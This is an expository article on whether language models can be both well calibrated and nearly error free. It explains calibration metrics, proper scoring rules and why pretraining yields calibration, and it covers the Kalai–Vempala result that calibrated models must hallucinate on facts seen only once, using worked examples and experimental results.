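# Can a language model be both well calibrated and nearly error free?

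## What calibration and error mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their replies by drawing words from those probabilities. Some of the replies are plausible but false, a kind of error that researchers call a hallucination. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out true, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct and the rest are wrong. A user who cannot check an answer would like both few wrong answers and a reliable warning on the ones that may be wrong. Whether one model can offer both depends a good deal on how "calibrated" and "error" are defined, because researchers use each word for several things.

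### A probability distribution over text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define the model simply as a probability distribution D over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$D(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} D(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

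The same model can therefore predict the next token in text that somebody else wrote, or generate new text by drawing one token after another. A model that predicts well may still generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. On a phone keyboard, "sandwich" and "salad" are both sensible suggestions after "tuna". But if a model draws a complete sentence of this kind at random from equally sensible probabilities, the sentence will almost always be false.

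Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, fits the model's distribution to a very large body of text by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the real text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the total before averaging. If the probability was 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Minimizing this loss also tends to push the model towards calibration. Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant using example answers, human preferences between answers, or automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Reducing hallucinations is often one of the goals of post-training.

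### Dawid's weather forecaster

The standard account of calibration comes from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days when he puts the chance of rain at about 30%, and likewise for his other forecast values. Plotting the observed share of rainy days against the forecast gives his calibration curve, which is the diagonal if he is well calibrated. Dawid valued this criterion partly because it requires only forecasts and outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on any particular day.

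With a finite record, researchers usually summarize the curve in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of forecasts that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

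Here N is the number of forecasts and B_m is the m-th bin. Ten invented rain forecasts show the arithmetic.

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. The same calculation applies to a language model, with answers in place of days and "correct" in place of "rain".

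The ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. If all ten days go in a single bin, the average forecast is 56% and it rained on 50% of days, so the ECE falls to 0.06, because forecasts that were too low partly cancel forecasts that were too high. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this sensitivity to binning among the metric's main weaknesses, along with statistical bias. The bottom row illustrates the bias. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on four days has about a 29% chance of seeing exactly three wet days, which would produce a gap of 0.15 through luck alone.

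### One birthday, two kinds of calibration

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers are wrong, because the real date is in autumn. Whether they also indicate bad calibration depends on which quantities one compares.

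Generative calibration compares the model's output with the training distribution, which is the distribution of text that the training data came from. Different wordings of the same statement count as one statement. The model generates statement y with probability g(y), and y has frequency p(y) in the training distribution. Kalai and Vempala's condition is that, for every value z, the statements with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z.

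Suppose that one statement in a million in the source gives Kalai's birthday, always correctly, and that no other statements share the probabilities involved. A model that generates the true date with a probability of one in a million, and never generates the other 364, meets the condition. A model with no information about the date also meets it if it spreads the same one in a million evenly over all 365 dates, because the total probability of those dates is then the same in the model and in the source. Of the birthdays this second model generates for Kalai, 364 in 365 will be false. A model that puts the full one in a million on a false date, such as 15 June, fails because the source never contains that statement. Generative calibration therefore rules out misplaced certainty but allows a model that lacks information to spread probability evenly over the possibilities, and Kalai and Vempala's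 lower bound on errors relies on this.

Answer calibration compares a model's confidence in its answers with how often they are correct. Suppose the model gives Kalai's birthday as "15 June" with a confidence of 1 in 365. That confidence is about right if one guess in 365 is correct over many people whose birthdays the model has no information on. Similarly, 70% of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence have to be correct. The answer about Kalai alone can't show whether the model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of a whole set of answers.

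The two standards can conflict. If nine out of ten mentions of a fact in the source repeat a popular mistake, a generatively calibrated model may repeat it just as often, and each repetition counts as wrong under answer calibration. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by assuming that the training data contain only facts. Generative calibration is also much harder to measure, because the same fact can be worded in so many ways. Its inventors concede that measuring it may be intractable outside synthetic settings, and most experiments on calibration concern answers.

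Papers use similar terms for different kinds of calibration. Kalai and Vempala describe their generative notion as "semantic-level", while *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic calibration" for a form of answer calibration. Both distinguish the meaning of a text from its individual tokens. This distinction matters because trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated token by token but wrote mostly gibberish. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "miscalibration" more broadly. It includes, for example, a model that returns 7 more than 60% of the time when a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10. Neither birthday test applies to that case, because the prompt itself specifies the distribution the model should match.

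### Where the confidence number comes from

A weather forecaster announces his probability. With a language model, researchers have to extract one, and they have three usual ways of doing it.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. When a multiple-choice question labels its options with letters, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found their largest models well calibrated in this format. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" divide the probability of a single answer between them, and a long answer has a low probability just because it is long. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues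 also tried showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and using the probability of "True" as the model's confidence in that answer.

Repeated sampling can measure a model's confidence in an answer regardless of how the answer is worded. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to the same question and use a second model to reduce each to a short standard form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Three samples on Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, so each had a share of one third, and more samples would probably have lowered the highest share. A user who asked only once would have seen one date with no sign of doubt.

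The third way is to prompt the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. This matters in practice because users see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it.

These readings can differ widely for the same model. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held every answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read its token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average ECE barely moved, from 0.309 to 0.308, because underconfidence had turned into overconfidence and ECE treats the two alike. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of context changed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated. The gap between the two can also vary by language.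 On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, but practically no difference in English. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies which signal the researchers read and how.

### Errors, abstention and coverage

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones, which include "I don't know", and errors. A model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors. Hallucinations are errors that are plausible falsehoods, so a misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination.

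A model abstains when it declines to answer a question, and its coverage is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its coverage is 70%. Its error rate is 10% of the questions asked, or about 14% of the questions answered, so the denominator needs stating. A model that always abstains makes no errors but has zero coverage, so a low error rate is impressive only alongside decent coverage. How much a model gains by abstaining selectively depends on whether its confidence is low on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

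A well calibrated model can still give wrong answers. Of ten answers it gives with 70% confidence, about three should be wrong. The damaging errors are confident mistakes, wrong answers given with high confidence or without any sign of doubt. If a model answers every question and is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is one minus its average confidence, so an error rate of 2% requires an average confidence of 98%. Such a model can be both calibrated and nearly error free only if it is almost certain of almost every answer.

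### Why having both is hard

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day is well calibrated, although his forecasts never distinguish wet days from dry ones. The table compares forecasts for five wet days and five dry days, assuming that it rains on half the days of the year. Discrimination, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting as half.

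| Forecaster | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten forecasts | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% on each wet day, 30% on each dry day | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 100% on each wet day, 0% on each dry day | 0 | 1.00 |

The forecaster in the third row has the opposite problem from the yearly-average man. Anyone who took an umbrella whenever his forecast was above 50% would never get wet or carry it for nothing, but his numbers are badly calibrated, because it always rains on his 70% days. Only the perfect predictor in the last row is both well calibrated and error free. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that accuracy and calibration are complementary and need not conflict, since the true probabilities are both as accurate as possible and perfectly calibrated. Some error can remain with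 weather, because even the true probability of rain may be 60%. A birthday is a settled fact, so a predictor with the correct date puts all its probability on that date and makes no mistakes.

The definitions allow a model to be both calibrated and error free, but learning to be error free is difficult. A base model that matched the training distribution exactly would make no errors if the text contained none, but Kalai and colleagues note that it would need a prohibitively large amount of training data. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model can't learn a date that never appeared in its training text. Calibration is much easier to achieve, and Kalai and Vempala observe that simple adjustments to the probabilities can calibrate any existing predictor. A model trained on finite data can therefore be calibrated and still lack many of the facts that people ask it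 about, and on those questions it has to guess or abstain.

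## Why next-word training produces calibration

Base models tend to be well calibrated, at least on short answers, even though pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss on existing text and never explicitly compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. The explanation starts with a property that this loss shares with good methods of scoring weather forecasts.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70% and will be scored on the probability he states and whether it rains. A scoring rule is proper if his expected score is best when he says 70%, and strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score. Błasiok and colleagues state the condition for a loss, where lower is better. If the outcome y is 1 with probability v\* and 0 otherwise, the loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the stated probability v equals v\*.

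The cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no outcome is

$$\ell(y,v) = -y\ln v-(1-y)\ln(1-v)$$

and its expected value is −v\* ln v − (1 − v\*) ln(1 − v). The derivative with respect to v is zero only where v\*/v = (1 − v\*)/(1 − v), which means v = v\*. The squared loss (y − v)² is strictly proper too. The absolute error |y − v| looks just as natural but is not proper, as the expected losses for a day with a true 70% chance of rain show.

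| Stated chance | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.300 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster does best by saying there is a 100% chance of rain, but under cross-entropy, that forecast would give him an infinite loss after a single dry day. Cross-entropy works the same way when there are thousands of possible outcomes, as there are for the next token.

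The predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy always assigns the true probability, so it is calibrated. But no real model is close to that predictor. Training searches a restricted family of models and stops somewhere near a minimum, so if it produces calibration, the calibration must follow from a condition much weaker than perfect prediction.

### When no relabelling lowers the loss

Błasiok and colleagues identify that condition. Take a predictor f that assigns each case x a probability f(x). A relabelling κ replaces each prediction with another one that depends only on the old prediction. It might turn every 70% into 60%, for instance, and leave all other predictions alone. For any strictly proper loss, f is perfectly calibrated exactly when

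$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,f(x))]\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,\kappa(f(x)))]\quad\text{for every relabelling }\kappa$$

To prove this, suppose first that f is calibrated, and consider the group of cases that it labels v. The outcome is 1 in a fraction v of them, so the group behaves like a single event with probability v, and under a proper loss no other label has a lower expected loss. Averaging over all the groups gives the inequality. Now suppose that f is not calibrated, and that each group is relabeled with the fraction of its cases in which the outcome was 1. Because the loss is strictly proper, it falls in every group whose label was wrong and stays the same in the others, so the total falls.

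If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, lowering that confidence to 60% reduces cross-entropy by about 0.023 per question. The gain is small, but it requires no new knowledge about any question.

Dawid's forecaster who gives the yearly average every day has a high loss, but relabelling can't reduce it because his only label is already correct. A model can thus be far from the lowest possible loss and still be calibrated, as long as relabelling can't reduce its loss.

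This version of the claim allows any relabelling at all, including one that sends 70.0% to 60% and leaves 70.1% untouched. A neural network can't be expected to represent such jumps, and its calibration will never be perfect. The robust version therefore considers only gentle adjustments from v to v + η(v), where η is 1-Lipschitz: the adjustments to two predictions never differ by more than the predictions themselves do. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the most that an adjustment of this kind can take off the expected squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues compare it with the smooth calibration error,

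$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big]$$

where η ranges over 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. This error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor, and it avoids the sudden jumps of the ECE. The two quantities bound each other:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\le \mathrm{pGap}(f)\le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$$

Both halves come from expanding a square. For a given η, write c for the expectation in the definition of smCE, and m for the average of η(f(x))². Adding βη(f(x)) to every prediction changes the expected squared loss by

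$$\beta^2 m-2\beta c$$

For the left half, setting β to c lowers the loss by at least c², since m is at most 1. No adjustment can lower the loss by more than pGap, so c² is at most pGap for every η. For the right half, setting β to 1 lowers the loss by at most 2c, since m is never negative, and c is never more than the smooth calibration error.

If the best gentle adjustment would lower the squared loss by 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the adjustments apply to the logit, ln(v/(1 − v)), which is the number a network computes just before converting it into a probability. In that case, the error is at most 0.02 if the best adjustment would lower the cross-entropy by 0.0008.

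### Why minimizing the loss is not always enough

The user guide of scikit-learn, a software library, claims that logistic regression gives well calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes a proper loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample. In half of the cases, y = 0 and x is spread evenly between −3 and 1. In the other half, y = 1 and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability that y = 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

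Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve to these three flat steps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy rises from about 19% at x = −1 to about 81% at x = 1, although the true probability is 50% throughout that range, so when the model assigns a probability of 75%, it is right half the time.

One of the S-shaped curves, the flat line at 50%, is perfectly calibrated. But its loss is 0.69, compared with about 0.42 for the fitted curve, so minimizing the loss favors a less calibrated curve. Changing the fitted curve's predictions between 19% and 81% to 50%, those below 19% to 0%, and those above 81% to 100% would lower the loss further, to 0.35. Logistic regression can't do this because its logit must be a linear function of x.

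A deep network is less restricted, since a few extra layers can represent a gentle adjustment of its output. Błasiok and colleagues assume that training finds the network that minimizes squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, and that a gentle adjustment never adds more than 1 to the complexity. They prove that pGap is then at most λ, since otherwise a gentle adjustment would reduce the loss by more than it added to the complexity term, and that the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of λ. Ordinary training changes the parameters in many small steps, and it is only conjectured to behave like this. The informal argument is that a long training run would find such an easy improvement, or that the developers would have added a layer to get it.

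All these results concern the loss on new data. That may be why an older generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated even though its developers also minimized cross-entropy. They trained on small datasets until the network fitted almost every example, which made the training loss a poor guide to the loss on new images. A language model typically sees so much text that its training loss is close to its loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

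### The same argument for whole texts

A base model assigns probabilities to whole texts, so its forecasts are not simple statements about rain. Kalai and colleagues adapt the argument with a single, very crude adjustment. Let p be the training distribution and p̂ the model's distribution. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible texts that contain errors. Their calibration gap is the difference between the total probability of these likely texts in the model and in the training distribution:

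$$\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$$

Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, leave the other texts alone, and divide everything by a constant so that the probabilities again add up to 1. That constant is 1 + (s − 1)p̂(A). The preprint calls the rest "a simple calculation"; Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture by Kalai at MIT, write it out. A text in A gains ln s in log-probability, every text loses the logarithm of the constant, and a share p(A) of the training distribution lies in A. The new loss is therefore

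$$L(s)=L(1)-p(A)\ln s+\ln\big(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

and its slope is

$$L'(s)=-\frac{p(A)}{s}+\frac{\hat p(A)}{1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)}$$

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of the loss is p̂(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. Unless δ is zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model is not at a minimum.

Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on texts in A, but only 50% of the training distribution lies in A. The slope of the loss is then 0.1, and the loss falls as s decreases to two thirds. There the model puts exactly 50% on A, and its average loss per text is about 0.02 lower. δ should be small if the model's family can make this adjustment at least approximately and training has come close to a local minimum.

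A small δ is a weaker condition than Kalai and Vempala's generative calibration, which requires a match at every level of probability, while δ compares two totals at one threshold. A weather forecaster could be tested in a similar way by taking only the days with a forecast above some fixed value and checking whether the average forecast on those days matched the frequency of rain. A model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero, because none of its texts is above the threshold. A model that never makes an error, because it draws evenly from all the valid statements, also has a δ of zero if errors outnumber valid statements. By contrast, a model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 unless the training data are full of that phrase. The threshold is 1/|E| because that value is needed for a theorem that links δ to a model's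 error rate.

The quantity δ is also easy to estimate. An auditor can sample training texts and generated texts, then compare the shares that the model rates above the threshold. However, little of the published evidence measures δ. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plot showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but the plot covers multiple-choice questions with options A to D, so it measures answer calibration. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call δ a weak form of calibration and write only that pretrained models satisfy "related forms" of it.

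### Other features of the text

Rescaling also works for features other than high probability. If ungrammatical sentences are more common in a model's output than in its training text, the model could lower its loss by making them less likely. Cao and Vempala (2025) build on this idea in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* to prove a much more general theorem for recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time while updating a memory.

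A detector looks at a passage and the k tokens after it, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage α is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on real ones. Multiplying the probability of the continuations it flags by e^−α (on suitably spaced blocks of k tokens) lowers the model's average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). With an advantage of 0.1 and a window of ten tokens, the reduction is at least 0.00025.

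Cao and Vempala rule out a small detector with an advantage above ε without having to find one. They train a network, then a slightly larger one, and keep the smaller if the larger one lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k. If such a detector existed, the larger network could have included it and lowered the loss by more. With a randomly chosen starting size, two networks are enough at least 90% of the time. The required network size grows polynomially with k and does not depend on document length.

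The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Its bound on the network's computing time grows exponentially with k. The theorem also covers only detectors of limited size. A small network can check arithmetic or grammar, but one that detects false birthdays would have to store the correct ones. Training can therefore make a model's text resemble real text in every way that a small network can check, while the dates in it are still wrong.

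Measurements on long texts are less encouraging. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines whether a model's uncertainty in its own text, measured as entropy, matches its loss on human text. It reviews earlier work which found that entropy per token rises and errors become more frequent as the generated text gets longer. Developers usually respond by cutting off the least likely tokens during generation, which improves quality but reduces diversity. The model then no longer samples from the distribution that pretraining fitted, so the arguments above do not directly apply to its output.

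### From wordings to meanings

None of this yet implies that a model's confidence in an answer is right, because one answer has many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues, who merge wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" when they sample answers, describe the merging as a function B that sorts all possible replies to a question into groups. For question x, the model's probability for group k is the sum over all the replies z in the group:

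$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z\mid x)$$

The group with the highest total is the model's answer, and that total is its confidence. Calibration with respect to B is answer calibration for these groups, where the model counts as right if the reference answer falls in its top group. B doesn't have to sort replies by meaning and could, for example, sort them by their first letter. A model might be calibrated for some choices of B and not for others.

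The relabelling argument carries over to the groups. For each question, multiply the probability of every reply in the top group by e^τ, where τ may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question, and rescale. The calculation is the same as for δ, with the top group in place of A. For one question, as the adjustment is phased in from zero, the loss starts to change at the rate

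$$\tau\cdot(\text{confidence}-\text{correct})$$

where "correct" is 1 if the reference answer is in the top group and 0 if it isn't. If the average of this rate is zero for every choice of τ, then accuracy must equal confidence at each level of confidence. And because the loss is convex in these adjustments, a zero slope means that none of them can lower it. Nakkiran and colleagues thus have a full proof that a model is calibrated with respect to B exactly when no adjustment of this family improves its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated and nearly optimal go together.

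What remains is to explain why pretraining would find these adjustments. A model produces one token at a time, so it can only raise or lower the chance of a "Paris" answer by changing its probabilities for individual tokens, starting with the first. The correct change is to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

and rescale, where g is the chance that the reply will end up in the top group if it continues with that token. Take a model that has 70% confidence in Paris and should have 60%, which requires e^τ to be about 0.64. The numbers in this example are invented.

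| First token | Probability before | Chance of ending in "Paris" group | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 100% | 0.64 | 34% |
| "It's" | 40% | 75% | 0.73 | 39% |
| "Rome" | 20% | 0% | 1 | 27% |

To set the multiplier for "It's", the model needs an internal estimate that a reply beginning this way will name Paris three times out of four. It must predict its own answer before writing it. Researchers can test this condition without an answer key, because the model has to predict only what it will answer, not whether the answer is right.

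The formula is proved, and it implies that a small addition to the model could represent the adjustment if the model already has the values of g. It doesn't establish whether training would learn that addition. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on the conjecture that a base model has already made every improvement to its loss that is easy for it to learn. A theorem from 2024 partially supports this conjecture. It shows, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments can further reduce the loss of a network that has the lowest loss among slightly larger networks. The theorem doesn't cover how developers actually train language models.

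The conjecture also has to hold for each set of questions separately, not just on average over the pretraining text. That is plausible for ordinary trivia but less so for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, where Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated.

### Three predictions and 650 tests

The mechanism leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, because they can usually predict roughly what they are about to answer. Models that have gone through reinforcement learning or similar post-training need not be calibrated, because their last stage of training did not minimize a proper loss. Models that reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought) need not be calibrated either, because a model can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it.

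Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA was built to be hard for OpenAI's models. They gave the models five worked examples in each prompt and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of the ECE.

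Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. The instruction-tuned versions were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. These are the calibration errors for four pairs of models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, phrase | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
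|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.527 | 0.209 | 0.090 |

The calibration error of an overconfident model can't exceed the share of questions it gets wrong, so errors of about 0.95 mean that the tuned Qwen models were almost certain of their answers and wrong on roughly 95% of them. But Qwen models often began to reason even when the prompt asked for a bare answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded replies that ran too long. The remaining replies show how the models guess at competition problems without working them out, which is not how most people would use them. With reasoning, the tuned Qwen models had much smaller errors, which were also smaller than those of their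 base versions.

Unlike tuning, reasoning made the base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. For example, a model might reach the correct total in 55 of 100 attempts and many different wrong totals in the rest. Its confidence would then be 55% for an answer that is almost certainly correct. This is miscalibration, but hardly a confident mistake. Taking the most common answer avoids most of these errors, but someone who samples only one reply would still get a wrong total almost half the time.

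To see which part of post-training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it. One was trained further on example answers, again with the cross-entropy loss. The other went through that stage and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not use a proper loss. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory well, although it covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models. It also suggests that the miscalibration comes from the kind of loss and not from instruction tuning as such. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed it to "RL instruction-tuning" in the preprint's abstract but widened this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the ICLR 2026 abstract, a phrase that would also cover the model trained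 only on example answers.

A further experiment tested the mechanism more directly. The researchers took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on to each, called a LoRA adapter, to state immediately what the model would eventually answer on GSM8K. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter learned this easily and poorly calibrated where the adapter had difficulty. The result supports the mechanism, but there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and the badly calibrated ones were the reasoning runs plus the smallest model answering in sentences. Some other difference between reasoning and direct answers could produce much the same pattern.

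Size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest, and Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they used multiple-choice questions and took confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. When confidence comes from sampled answers, a small base model that gets most trivia questions wrong can be as well calibrated as a large one that gets most of them right, because its answers vary more and its confidence is therefore lower.

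## Why a calibrated model errs on facts it saw once

Kalai and Vempala prove that if a model is close to generative calibration, the fraction of its output that is false must be at least roughly the singleton rate. The singleton rate is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training documents. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, whatever its architecture or computing power, because the proof depends only on what an algorithm can infer from the training data.

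### An ideal world for the model

The proof starts with a setting that excludes the usual explanations for false output, such as bad data and misleading questions. The training data consist of n documents drawn independently from a fixed source. Each document contains at most one "factoid", a plausible piece of information that could be true or false, but all factoids from this source are true. The model then generates documents without a prompt, although a fixed opening such as "Document:" would make no difference. If a model must make errors even here, bad data and misleading questions can't be the only causes of hallucination.

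These factoids are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them and nobody can work out an unseen one from the others. A person's birthday is arbitrary, and so is what they ate for lunch last Tuesday. The inequality 572 < 120523 is systematic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen it. The boundary is not always sharp, since what someone eats for lunch becomes systematic if they eat the same lunch in the same place every day. Kalai and Vempala exclude such people from their example.

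As before, p(y) is the frequency of statement y in the source, and g(y) is the probability that the model generates it. O is the set of statements observed in the training data, U is the set of all unobserved statements, and H is the set of false statements. The training data contain no errors, so U includes every false statement, along with every true statement that does not appear in the data.

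### Estimating what the training data lack

The missing mass, p(U), is the probability that the next document from the source will contain a fact absent from the training data. The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this probability by counting, using only the training data. Ten invented documents that each give one birthday can serve as an example.

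| Whose birthday | Documents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 4 |
| Marie Curie | 3 |
| A retired judge | 1 |
| A village baker | 1 |
| A school caretaker | 1 |

Three of the ten documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the sample, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/10.

We can see why this works by comparing each document's fact with those in the other nine. Only the facts about the judge, the baker and the caretaker are new, which is three in ten. The next document comes from the same source, so its chance of containing a new fact should be about the same. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after nine draws instead of ten, but on average the difference is at most 1/n.

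Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million documents, the estimate is within about 0.006 of the missing mass at least 95% of the time, for any source.

Three of the five *distinct* birthdays in the table are singletons, but the estimate divides by the ten documents, so it is 3/10 and not 3/5. In a real corpus the two fractions can differ much more. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge to its pretraining data, counts about 993,000 entities that have exactly one hyperlink in its corpus. They make up 23% of linked entities but only 0.9% of the 115 million hyperlinks. The singleton rate for facts is probably much higher than this rate for entities, since a text may mention a person fifty times and give her birthday once.

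More data does not necessarily eliminate singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that in power-law distributions, which are common in language, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. The web contains many obscure facts, such as those in the minutes of public meetings, even though most facts that come to mind are well known.

### Miscalibration as a distance

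The theorem also needs a measure of how far a model is from generative calibration. First, sort all the statements into groups to which the model gives the same probability. Then replace each statement's true frequency with the average for its group, written p̄(y). The miscalibration is the distance between these averages and the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)=\frac12\sum_{y}\bigl|\bar p(y)-g(y)\bigr|$$

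Half the sum is the amount of probability that would have to move between statements for the two to match. For example, a small invented world has six statements, of which only A, B and C are true.

| Statement | Frequency in source | Group average | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
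| F | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The differences between the last two columns add up to 0.40, so the miscalibration is half that, 0.20. A model that used the group averages as its probabilities would have a miscalibration of zero, but it would still generate D, E or F 15% of the time. It can't distinguish the rare truth C from the three falsehoods, and it can give all four the same probability and still be calibrated.

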